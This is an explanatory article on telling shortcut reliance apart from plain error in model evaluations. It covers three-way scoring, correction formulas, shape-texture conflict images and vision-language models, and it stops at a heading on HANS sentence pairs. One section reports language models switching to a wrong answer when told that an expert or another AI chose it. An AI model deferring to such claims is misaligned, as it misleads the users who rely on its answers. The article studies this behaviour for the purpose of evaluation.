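# Separating shortcut reliance from plain error in model evaluations

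## How wrong answers are sorted, and why accuracy is not enough

An AI model can give a wrong answer because it followed a feature of the question that usually goes with the right answer but this time did not, or because it attempted the task properly and made a mistake. The difference matters for predicting what the model will do next. A model that makes mistakes on one program in ten will probably do so about as often on similar programs, whereas a model that judges a function by its name will look flawless until a function has a misleading name, and then it will fail in a predictable direction. Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, can't separate the two kinds of error because each lowers it by the same amount. To tell them apart, testers write questions on which the misleading feature points to one particular wrong answer, then count how often the model's wrong answers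 match it.

Suppose a person sorts the household post into bills, advertisements, invitations and personal letters. Bills nearly always come in brown envelopes, so the sorter stops opening the brown ones and puts them straight on the pile of bills. This works for months, until a wedding invitation arrives in a brown envelope and goes on the same pile. The envelope's colour is a *cue*, a feature of the input that often goes with the right answer but does not determine it. Sorting by colour is a *shortcut*, a rule that bases the answer on a cue instead of on the evidence the task is about, which here is the envelope's contents.

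The invitation in the brown envelope is a *conflict item*, a test item on which the cue and the relevant evidence point to different answers. The wrong answer that the cue points to, "bill", is the *lure*. A bill in a brown envelope is an *aligned item*, because colour and contents point to the same answer. The invitation without its envelope is a *neutral item*, the same item with the cue removed or made uninformative. Someone who checked the sorter's work only on aligned items would never discover that the sorter doesn't open brown envelopes.

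Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, brought together failures that researchers had been describing separately as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner). They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Their examples include image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and laboratory rats that appeared to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. They also trained a small network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same sort but fell to random guessing once position stopped being informative. Shape and position had always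 agreed in training, so nothing in the data favoured one over the other. By 2020 researchers were already building conflict items, including images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which word-matching rules fail.

Many tests of language models infer shortcut use from a fall in accuracy. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked models whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. To test whether negation words act as a cue for "contradiction", they added irrelevant true statements such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains "not" would show such a fall, but so would a model that is confused by the odd wording and spreads its errors over all the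 labels.

### Three-way scoring

The remedy is to sort the wrong answers. The scorer records each answer to a conflict item as correct, a *cue-matching error* (a wrong answer that equals the lure, whether or not the cue caused it) or an *other error* (any other wrong answer). Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) scored reasoning puzzles this way in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, calling the categories correct, intuitive and atypical.

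Suppose two models each answer 100 conflict items with four options apiece, and each gets 60 right.

| | Correct | Cue-matching errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 36 | 4 |
| Model B | 60 | 14 | 26 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, but nine in ten of model A's errors fall on the lure, one option out of three, while model B's are spread about as they would be if the lure had no effect. Fixing model A means breaking its reliance on the cue. That would do almost nothing for model B, which needs to get better at the task.

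If a model may decline to answer, refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly downloadable language models on questions with a right answer, a lure, two other wrong answers and the option "Insufficient information". The cue was a passage stating a true fact about the wrong year, place or entity. When this passage was added to questions the models had answered correctly without it, they chose the lure 29.3% of the time and one of the other two wrong answers 1.7% of the time. They abstained on 12.2% and stayed right on 56.8%. When the models were told to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain, the lure rate fell by about half, to 15.1%, but abstentions rose to 77.9% and correct answers fell to 7.0%. The abstentions are not exactly a fault, since the models were more or less following the instruction, but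 the lower lure rate does not mean they had become better at answering.

### Subtracting coincidences

A *plain error* is a mistake that the cue did not cause. Some plain errors still match the cue by coincidence, and the errors that don't match it can be used to estimate how many.

An item with k options has one right answer, one lure and k − 2 other wrong answers. Assume that plain errors fall evenly on all the wrong options. Following the cue always produces the lure, so every other error must be a plain one. Write O for the number of other errors. Each of the k − 2 options that are neither right nor the lure has then attracted O/(k − 2) plain errors on average, and by the even-spread assumption the lure has attracted the same number. Subtract that from L, the number of cue-matching errors:

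shortcut errors = L − O/(k − 2)

With four options, the divisor is 2. Model A made 36 cue-matching errors and 4 others, which gives 36 − 4/2 = 34 shortcut errors. Model B made 14 cue-matching errors and 26 others, which gives 14 − 26/2 = 1, but that 1 is not evidence of a shortcut error. If all 40 of a model's errors were plain and evenly spread across the wrong options, about 13 of them, give or take 3, would fall on the lure. Model B's 14 is within that range, and model A's 36 is far above it.

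The formula needs at least three options. With only two, every error falls on the lure, leaving no other errors from which to estimate coincidences. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each listed option without writing out any reasoning. In one experiment, Jev played simple games with three possible moves against a rational opponent. The lure was the move with the highest average payoff, which is a poor choice in these games because the opponent does not play at random. The lure accounted for 90% of Jev's errors, compared with the 50% expected if errors were spread evenly. After the correction for coincidences, 80 of every 100 errors count as shortcut errors.

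Examiners have used the same reasoning for decades. Frary (2025), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a teaching module that dates from 1988, explains the formula R − W/(C − 1), where R and W count right and wrong answers and C is the number of choices. A student with 25 right and 12 wrong on five-choice questions scores 22, because someone who guesses blindly and misses 12 times can be expected to guess right about 3 times. This formula estimates how many right answers were lucky guesses, while the shortcut formula estimates how many choices of the lure were unlucky guesses. Both assume that anyone who does not know the answer guesses blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called that assumption "usually totally implausible". As Frary notes, students with partial knowledge rule out some wrong choices before guessing, and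 students with misinformation may rule out the right answer and guess among the rest.

Models presumably do both. A model that never uses the cue might always rule out one of the two wrong options other than the lure, and pick evenly between the remaining one and the lure when it errs. If it made 20 cue-matching errors and 20 other errors, the formula would give 10 shortcut errors when there are none. An unusually attractive option other than the lure inflates O, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative. Overestimates seem more common, since test writers try to make the lure believable, and a believable wrong answer draws errors with or without a cue.

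### Comparing with the cue removed

Neutral items address this directly, because they show how often the model picks the lure option when nothing points to it. Let Lc be the rate of lure answers with the cue and Ln the rate on the same items without it. Suppose the cue triggers the shortcut on a share s of the items, and the answer there is always the lure. On the remaining 1 − s the model behaves as if the cue were absent and gives the lure answer at its usual rate, Ln. So

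Lc = s + (1 − s)Ln, which rearranges to s = (Lc − Ln)/(1 − Ln).

Model A gave the lure answer on 36 of its 100 conflict items. If it also gives that answer on 3 of the 100 neutral versions, then s = (0.36 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.03) = 0.34, or 34 items, which matches the even-spread formula's estimate. But if the lure is a common mistake anyway, and model A gives it on 28 of the neutral versions, then s = 0.08/0.72 = 0.11. The even-spread formula would still give 34, because it uses only the conflict items.

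Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, traces the expression for s to the psychologist Patricia Cheng's account of how people judge the strength of a cause when other causes of the same effect may also be present. It requires that the cue and all other causes of the lure operate independently, and that either is enough to produce it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, reach the same expression by assuming instead that nothing besides the cue differs between the two conditions, which a tester can arrange by using the same items in both, and that the cue never moves an answer away from the lure. Under these assumptions, s is the probability that an item that did not draw the lure without the cue would draw it with the cue.

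The assumption that the cue never repels is the more doubtful one. A model might detect the planted hint and avoid the option it names, even on items where it would otherwise have chosen that option. If the cue can repel as well as attract, Tian and Pearl's bounds make s only a lower limit, and the upper limit is Lc/(1 − Ln), capped at 1. For model A with a neutral lure rate of 3%, the range is 0.34 to 0.37, which is too narrow to matter much. With a neutral rate of 28%, it is 0.11 to 0.50. Tempting lures therefore make the estimate less precise even when neutral items are available.

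The neutral comparison can also mislead when a strong cue makes an item harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, such as by adding clutter or confusing the model about what the question asks. Say a model makes 9 errors on 100 neutral items, 3 on each wrong option, and the cue confuses it so that it makes 30, 10 on each. It has never followed the cue, yet s is 0.07/0.97, or about 7 items in 100. The even-spread formula correctly gives 10 − 20/2 = 0. Computing both estimates can help distinguish the two problems. An even-spread estimate well above the neutral one suggests that the lure was already tempting without the cue, while a neutral estimate well above the even-spread one suggests that the cue added difficulty. When the neutral items also show how plain errors divide between the lure and the other wrong options, a tester can use that division instead of assuming an even one. This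 deals with both problems, provided the cue does not change how plain errors divide.

A simpler way to use neutral items is to keep only those the model answers correctly and count how often it switches to the lure when the cue is added. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) applied this method to exam questions, adding claims such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was wrong. Across four kinds of claimed source combined, GPT-5.4 gave the named answer in 21.4% of all valid trials but in only 10.1% of those where it had been right without the claim. Part of the gap is coincidence, since the model would sometimes have chosen X anyway, but a model may also defer more readily on questions it cannot answer.

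However, a model can get a question right once without knowing the answer, and some of the switches would happen anyway if the question were asked again. In a check on 200 of their questions, Wang and colleagues found a lure rate of 27.7% among items that the models had got right under one ordering of the options, and 18.4% among items they had got right under three. Ravikiran and Vohra also ran every question with an irrelevant filler sentence, which gave them the data to measure this drift, but they do not report how often answers moved to the same wrong option in those runs. There is therefore no background rate to compare with their smallest rates, such as 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the claimed source was another AI assistant.

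### What aligned items add

Aligned items cannot produce cue-matching errors, because the cue points to the right answer, but they provide a comparison for conflict items. A model that relies on a shortcut should do well on aligned items and badly on conflict items, while a model that ignores the cue should do about equally well on both if the items are otherwise matched. In the household text game that Yang and colleagues used, a typical task is to put a clean knife in a drawer, and the shortcut is to pick a command that mentions something named in the task. On steps that require thinking ahead, Jev chose an acceptable command 99% of the time when the shortcut gave a right answer and 36% of the time when it did not, as when it went to the drawer with a knife it had not washed.

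Aligned items also help identify a model that has learned to avoid intuitive answers. Such a model would score very well on a test of only conflict items without being good at the task. Yang and colleagues checked for this with 150 trick questions, each of which had a control version whose intuitive answer was correct. Jev was right on 99% of the trick questions and 96% of the controls, so reflexively avoiding intuitive answers cannot explain its score.

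High accuracy on aligned items is weak evidence of skill, because a model can get them right by following the cue. In Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, the models averaged 49.9% accuracy with the filler sentence, 30.0% when the claimed expert named a wrong option and 84.9% when the expert named the right one. The extra 35 points came from the expert rather than a better grasp of the questions, though some of the movement towards the right answer may be spontaneous. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave Claude models a second try at questions they had answered wrongly, with no hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 15% right and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. These uncued changes favoured the correct option, so a correction that spread them evenly over all the options would attribute too many of them to the cue.

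## Images whose shape and texture disagree

The best-known conflict items come from image recognition. In photographs, a cat's shape and the texture of its fur nearly always occur together. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two with pictures that have the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They showed these to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through many layers of small learned filters and were then the standard tool for recognising objects.

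CNNs could still classify pictures with a scrambled overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but have no texture. Geirhos and colleagues found the same weakness with silhouettes and edge drawings. These results did not fit many researchers' assumption that CNNs recognise shapes, with early layers finding edges and later layers assembling them into parts and then whole objects. But a network trained on photographs may fail on any unfamiliar kind of picture, whichever cue it had been using. Conflict images reduce this problem because they look more like photographs.

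### Making and showing the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues made their test images from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and cat, and 48 texture images, three per category. The texture images for animals were usually patches of skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their texture images were pictures crowded with bottles. The researchers kept only images that all four of their networks classified correctly, because a texture that the networks could not recognise would be useless as a cue.

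The test images were made by style transfer, which combines the shape in an object photograph with the texture of another image. An image-recognition network processes both source images, and the program records which filters respond at which places in the object photograph and how strongly pairs of filters respond together across the texture image. The second record ignores position, so it captures something like texture. The program then repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a new image until it roughly reproduces both records. Five images for each of the 16 × 16 category pairings made 1,280 in all. In 80 of them, the shape and texture came from the same category, and leaving those out of the analysis gives 1,200 conflict items.

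Ten people saw every picture for about a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. For the networks, which had trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, the experimenters grouped its 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories.

Participants were told to click on the category they saw and that no answer was right or wrong. Strictly speaking, then, the experiment measures preference rather than error. Using it to test for shortcut reliance requires deciding that shape determines the correct category and that texture is the shortcut. That decision is a judgement about the task, though most people would agree that a cat with elephant skin is still a cat.

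When people chose either the shape category or the texture category, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. Among networks, the figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50's top label for the cat in elephant skin was "Indian elephant", and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat. Deeper, wider and more compact networks also had a texture bias, as did a network trained on a different photograph collection.

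### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks learn texture because it is often enough to classify ImageNet images. A network called BagNet, which can only use patches 9 pixels square, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. To make texture useless for predicting the label, the researchers repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A repainted lemur keeps its shape, but its fur may now look like brush strokes or mosaic tiles.

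Tiny patches were no longer enough to classify the repainted photographs, and the top-five accuracy of the 9-pixel BagNet fell to 10.0% on them, while a ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%. The retrained ResNet-50 gave 81% shape answers on the conflict images, up from 22%, with no change to its design. It also did fairly well on ordinary photographs (82.6%), whereas a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on repainted ones.

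The results are more mixed for the claim in the paper's full title that more shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. Training only on repainted photographs cut the network's first-guess accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds and then again on ordinary photographs raised it slightly, from 76.1% to 76.7%. On a standard benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, where lower scores are better, the ordinary network scored 76.7, the network trained on both kinds scored 69.3, and the network trained only on repainted photographs, which had the 81% shape bias, scored 77.3. This last network did better than the ordinary one on most of a separate set of distortions, so shape bias may help with some kinds of damage, but it was not enough to improve the benchmark score.

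### Answers that the ratio leaves out

The percentages above come from this formula:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The ratio excludes answers that match neither the shape category nor the texture category. Geirhos and colleagues charted how often such answers occurred and noted that many of the images were hard for both people and networks, but the ratio became the usual summary. Suppose two networks each classify the 1,200 conflict images as follows.

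| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 240 | 840 | 120 | 22% |
| Network Q | 60 | 210 | 930 | 22% |

Network P's answer matches one of the two cues in nine pictures out of ten, and network Q's in fewer than one out of four. Q's 930 "neither" answers are spread over 14 categories, about 66 to each, so its 60 shape answers are no more than guessing would produce. Q shows no sign of recognising shape, yet it has the same shape bias as P, which plainly recognises some shapes.

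Real networks can be closer to Q than to P. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs on the original conflict images. When the networks could use any of their labels, their first choice matched the shape in 4% of cases, the texture in 21%, and neither in the remaining 75%. When the scoring considered only the benchmark's own categories, 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture. Under this restricted scoring, if a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, and rabbit is not among the permitted categories, the scorer records "cat". For the same networks and images, these averages give a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set.

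The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse at texture. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, measured shape by itself, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network cannot tell the two pictures apart by the pieces' textures, and it gets credit only if it names both correctly. A standard ResNet-50 did so for 16.7% of the pairs. Networks trained on stylised images had a much higher shape bias than their ordinary counterparts but did little or no better on these pairs.

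Part of the jump from 22% to 81% may therefore reflect weaker use of texture rather than better recognition of whole shapes. Weaker use of texture can't explain the whole jump, since the 9-pixel BagNet failed on the repainted photographs and ResNet-50 did not. Perhaps the repainting forces a network to use parts of an object rather than tiny patches, but doesn't force it to use the whole shape.

### Counting the two answers separately

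Reporting both how often a model names the object and how often it names the texture separates texture choices from other errors. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) define conflict accuracy as the share of all conflict items on which the model names the object, and texture-choice rate as the share on which it names the texture's category. The remaining share is the rate of other errors. In this study, the object is the right answer because the models learn to name objects.

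Park and colleagues asked how reliable a cue has to be before a model starts to follow it. They took small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories, and blended a texture into each one, with a different texture for each category. In training, the texture matched the object in a set share of the pictures and belonged to another category in the rest. They call this share the cue's precision. With ten categories, chance would give a precision of 10%. In one version of the experiment, they left ready-made image-processing networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the networks' output. The table gives averages over seven kinds of image representation, with the last column calculated by subtraction.

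| Training pictures with the matching texture | Conflict accuracy | Texture-choice rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 30.9% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 25.8% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 3.1% |

In the first row, the eight remaining categories account for 38.2% of choices, an average of 4.8% each, which is almost exactly the texture-choice rate. The classifiers made many mistakes, but the texture apparently caused none of them. In the last row, nearly every mistake is a choice of the texture's category, although the classifiers in that row scored 100% on new pictures with matching textures.

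Two classifiers used the same vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The first was trained on pictures whose texture matched the object half the time, and the second on degraded pictures whose texture always matched. They scored 89.4% and 89.1% on test pictures that kept the pairing from their training. When shape and texture conflicted, the first named the object 72.5% of the time and the texture 8.9%, while the second named the object 3.7% of the time and the texture 85.1%. Degradation made the objects harder to see, but the texture still indicated the label, and the second classifier learned to use it.

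When Park and colleagues trained whole networks with textures matching at chance, the networks named the object in 30.5% of conflict items and the texture in 6.8%. The simple classifiers trained with textures that matched 25% of the time named the object in 55.2% and the texture in 9.9%. Shape bias would be 82% for the networks and 85% for the classifiers, which would hide the fact that the classifiers recognised the object almost twice as often.

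After one more pass through training pictures with highly predictive textures, the whole networks' conflict accuracy dropped from 30.5% to 4.7%, and their texture-choice rate rose from 6.8% to 82.7%. After 48 passes, they chose the texture every time. The images use artificial overlays, and the results for the simple classifiers do not show how the underlying networks came to process images as they do. But the results are consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' view that reliance on texture depends heavily on which features predict the labels in the training data.

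### Whether the cue is texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, doubt that the conflict images isolate texture. A texture image full of clocks contains round outlines and hands, and style transfer carries pieces of them into the new picture, along with the colours. A network that answers "clock" may therefore be recognising small shapes. Style transfer also covers the background, so evidence for the texture category fills the whole picture, while evidence for the shape category occupies only part of it. In the human experiments, the response icons were simple shapes, which may have nudged undecided people towards the shape answer.

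In the original paper, Geirhos and colleagues also tested conflict images with a plain white background, which they made by cutting textures to the outline of an object. People still favoured shape, and the networks still differed from them, but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. Geirhos and colleagues found these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated in them. Still, the weaker result suggests that some of the original effect came from how the original images were made.

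Burgert and colleagues also object more generally that a conflict image shows only which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. A network could follow texture in every conflict and still depend mostly on shape in ordinary photographs, where the two agree. To measure dependence, they removed one kind of information at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They tested the networks and twenty people on 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. This time people chose from an alphabetical grid of words, with an extra button for "not clear".

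Cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupted its overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape too. A filter that smooths fine surface detail but mostly preserves edges disrupted texture, and converting the picture to grey removed colour. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered ones. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.

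| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The 6 × 6 shuffle reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to little more than a quarter of its original level, although each square was about 37 pixels wide and kept its texture intact. A network that needed only small patches of texture, such as fur or metal, should have lost much less accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. They also found that what networks rely on varies with the subject of the images. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images lost far more accuracy from smoothing than networks trained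 on everyday photographs did.

The original paper contrasted local textures with *global* shapes. A network that keeps 83% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle does not depend heavily on the arrangement of the whole object, so the two papers agree on this point more than their titles suggest. However, people kept 96.5%, and that does not mean they ignore global shape. Nine large pieces probably leave enough of the object for anyone to recognise it.

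The comparison between texture and local shape has a different weakness because the alterations were not equally strong. Using measures of image detail and edge structure, Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. The two scales are not really comparable, but a network might lose more accuracy under shuffling simply because shuffling destroys more of the shape than smoothing does of the texture.

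Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, independent of the networks under test. They then computed how far apart the categories lie relative to the spread within each category. If J is this ratio, the damage done by an alteration is

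damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

For instance, if J falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. They blurred pictures to suppress texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths, and compared the results at similar levels of damage. All five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which would mean the networks rely more on texture than on shape after all.

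This is a fair answer to Burgert and colleagues, but it is not conclusive. Jiang and colleagues both matched the damage and replaced shuffling with warping, so the new alteration may partly explain the reversal. Blur is also a doubtful way to remove texture, because it weakens edges. In the 2018 experiments, blurring was the only distortion that hurt the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs more than the ordinary ResNet-50. If the drop in accuracy under blur measured reliance on texture, the former would count as more texture-reliant, even though its answers on conflict images were 81% shape.

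### REFINED-BIAS

Before redesigning the test's shape and texture cues, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape category and the texture category in each of the old pictures. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. This complicates the human result from 2018, because someone who answers "cat" without being able to make out the elephant skin hasn't shown a preference for shape. Geirhos and colleagues had also told a separate group to ignore shape and click on the texture category, and that group still gave many shape answers. The researchers took this to mean that people find shape extremely hard to ignore, but textures that people can't recognize would have the same effect.

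The new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, defines texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat, whether the outline of the whole object or a distinctive part. Ten of its categories, including hourglass and clock, are easy to recognise by shape, and ten others, including strawberry and cheetah, by texture. Kim and colleagues make each shape picture by isolating the object, blurring its interior and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. They make each texture picture by cutting patches from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranging them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

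Each picture scores 1/r, where r is the right label's place in the network's complete ranking of labels, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score over all the shape pictures, and its texture sensitivity is its average score over all the texture pictures. For example, three shape pictures with the right label in first, second and tenth place would give a shape sensitivity of (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. Kim and colleagues still compute a preference, shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, but they also report the sensitivities themselves, so networks like P and Q would no longer look alike.

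REFINED-BIAS changed several earlier conclusions. The standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old benchmark but 0.49, practically even, on the new one. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny changes designed to fool it, had seemed to produce a strong shape preference. On REFINED-BIAS it had no significant effect on preference and did not raise sensitivity to either cue. Similarly, when Doshi and colleagues tested networks with rearranged pieces, adversarial training raised shape bias but not the ability to recognise whole arrangements. Two quite different tests thus suggest that the old ratio overstated these networks' use of shape.

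The old results also conflicted over whether shape or texture preference correlates with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among networks of one design trained in different ways, accuracy rose with texture preference, but among different designs trained the same way, it rose with shape preference. On REFINED-BIAS, accuracy rises with shape preference in both comparisons, and among networks of one design it also rises with sensitivity to each cue. The two benchmarks also give different results when a network's numbers are stored with less and less precision, which makes it less accurate. On the old benchmark, shape preference seemed to increase. On REFINED-BIAS, sensitivity to both cues falls, which is more believable for a network that is getting worse overall.

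Kim and colleagues assume that certain training methods, including training on stylised images, should increase shape preference. Part of their case for the REFINED-BIAS benchmark is that it shows this increase where other tests do not. This reasoning is risky because stylised training helped little in the tests by Doshi and colleagues. The preference results also depend on the choice of categories, and became mixed and statistically insignificant when less distinctive ones were added.

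A larger difference from the 2018 experiment is that each picture in REFINED-BIAS contains only one cue, so the test measures how well a network recognises each cue when nothing competes with it. ImageNet-trained CNNs put the right label first for 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures. These figures can add up to more than 100% because no picture contains both cues. Kim and colleagues regard this as a sounder basis for judging preference, since a network cannot prefer a cue that it fails to recognise. But a network could recognise both cues perfectly and still follow texture whenever they disagree, and a test without conflict items would not detect this.

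### What survives of the texture claim

When ImageNet-trained CNNs gave either the shape or the texture category for the original pictures, they usually gave the texture category, while people usually gave the shape category. Critics accept this result but dispute what it means.

Defenders of the 2018 paper can answer part of this criticism from its text. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data", with their retrained ResNet-50 as evidence. They had not claimed that CNNs are *inherently* biased towards texture, which is the claim Burgert and colleagues dispute. Geirhos and colleagues also defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and gave a crowd of bottles as an example. By that definition, the small outlines in a texture image count as texture.

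This last answer is consistent, but it makes the claim weaker than it sounds. If "texture" includes the hands of clocks and the necks of bottles, a preference for texture means only that these networks tend to follow local detail over the form of the whole object, not that they ignore shape. That may be enough to predict errors, since a cat in elephant skin will probably get the label "elephant" whether the network responds to wrinkles or to small contours. Fixing the errors requires knowing which of these the network responds to, because training that scrambles surface patterns might leave small contours intact.

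The contrast with people also holds, though it is probably weaker. If we take the 78% and 42% from Kim and colleagues, and assume that being able to read the shape is independent of being able to read the texture, people could read only the shape in about 45% of the pictures, only the texture in 9%, and both in 33%. If they had no preference when they could read both, about 71% of their answers would go to shape. The observed figure was 96%. Showing the pictures for a fifth of a second may have hidden more of the texture than the later survey did, and the icons may have raised the shape figure a little, but both effects would have to be large to explain the difference between 71% and 96%. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with words, but they showed no conflict images, so we can't tell from their results how much the icons mattered.

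Researchers have not settled whether CNNs depend more on texture or on shape in ordinary photographs. The answer has so far varied with how texture and shape are removed, and every removal method also damages something else in the image.

### Vision-language models

Newer models that take images and text and answer in words behave differently from the networks of 2018. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave such models the original conflict images with a multiple-choice question. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50's 22% and well below the human 96%. They also reported the share of answers that matched either cue, which averaged 78.9% among the models that could do both this task and captioning. This share was useful for GPT-4V, which declined to answer in 131 of 1,280 cases, because the refusals lowered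 it but had no effect on the model's shape bias.

Learning from language may partly explain the higher shape bias. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compares image networks trained with and without language guidance on a small set of shape–texture conflicts. The unguided networks mostly followed texture, and the guided ones shifted markedly towards shape.

Because these models accept instructions, a tester can also ask them to go by shape or by texture. In the 2024 experiments, changing only the prompt's wording could bring shape bias as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little change in the share of answers that matched either cue. In the original study, people's shape bias shifted by a similar amount, from 96% to about 70%, when they were told to go by texture.

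*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) extended this to seven other conflicts and to newer models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5 models. One set of images had the name of one object printed across a photograph of another. Another set combined the coarse light and dark areas of one photograph with the fine detail of a second, which is probably the closest of the seven to a conflict between shape and texture. Nearly all the models named one of the conflicting categories in well over 90% of cases, so the ratio leaves out few answers.

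Models no longer all differ from people in the same direction. When asked simply which option best described the image, people chose the pictured object over the printed word 67.5% of the time. InternVL3.5-8B did so 56.7% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 93.4%, and among Qwen3.5 models of different sizes the rate ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. When coarse and fine structure conflicted, people chose the coarse image 79.5% of the time, while the four models reported in most detail did so between 42.1% and 60.4% of the time.

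Changing the instructions then helped distinguish preference from inability. When told to go by the object, those four models named it 96.5% to 99.0% of the time, and when told to go by the word, they named the word at least 98.5% of the time. InternVL3.5-8B had followed the printed word in 43.3% of cases under the neutral question, but it could evidently recognise the object in nearly all of them, so its word answers came from how it interpreted the question. Instructions had much less effect when the choice was between coarse and fine structure. When told to go by the coarse image, the models chose it only 56.5% to 67.5% of the time.

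Gavrikov and colleagues found that several of the cues that resisted instructions were hard to recover from the image information that reaches the language part of the model, so better wording would not have helped much. They then trained a few extra inputs to the image-processing part and left the rest of the model unchanged. With these inputs, the models used the requested cue in 87% to 99% of cases, both when choosing between coarse and fine structure and when choosing between foreground and background. With instructions alone, the same models had done so in at most 68% of cases.

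## Sentence pairs that defeat word-matching rules

"The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. A model that only compares words will get this wrong. Such pairs are conflict items, and hardly anyone would dispute their right answers, which is an advantage over pictures of cats with elephant skin.

In natural language inference, a model reads a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In 2019, researchers commonly trained models for this task on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection with about 393,000 training pairs, and tested them on other pairs from the same collection. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models could do well on such tests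 by following three simple rules, so they built the HANS test set to check.

### Three rules and thirty templates

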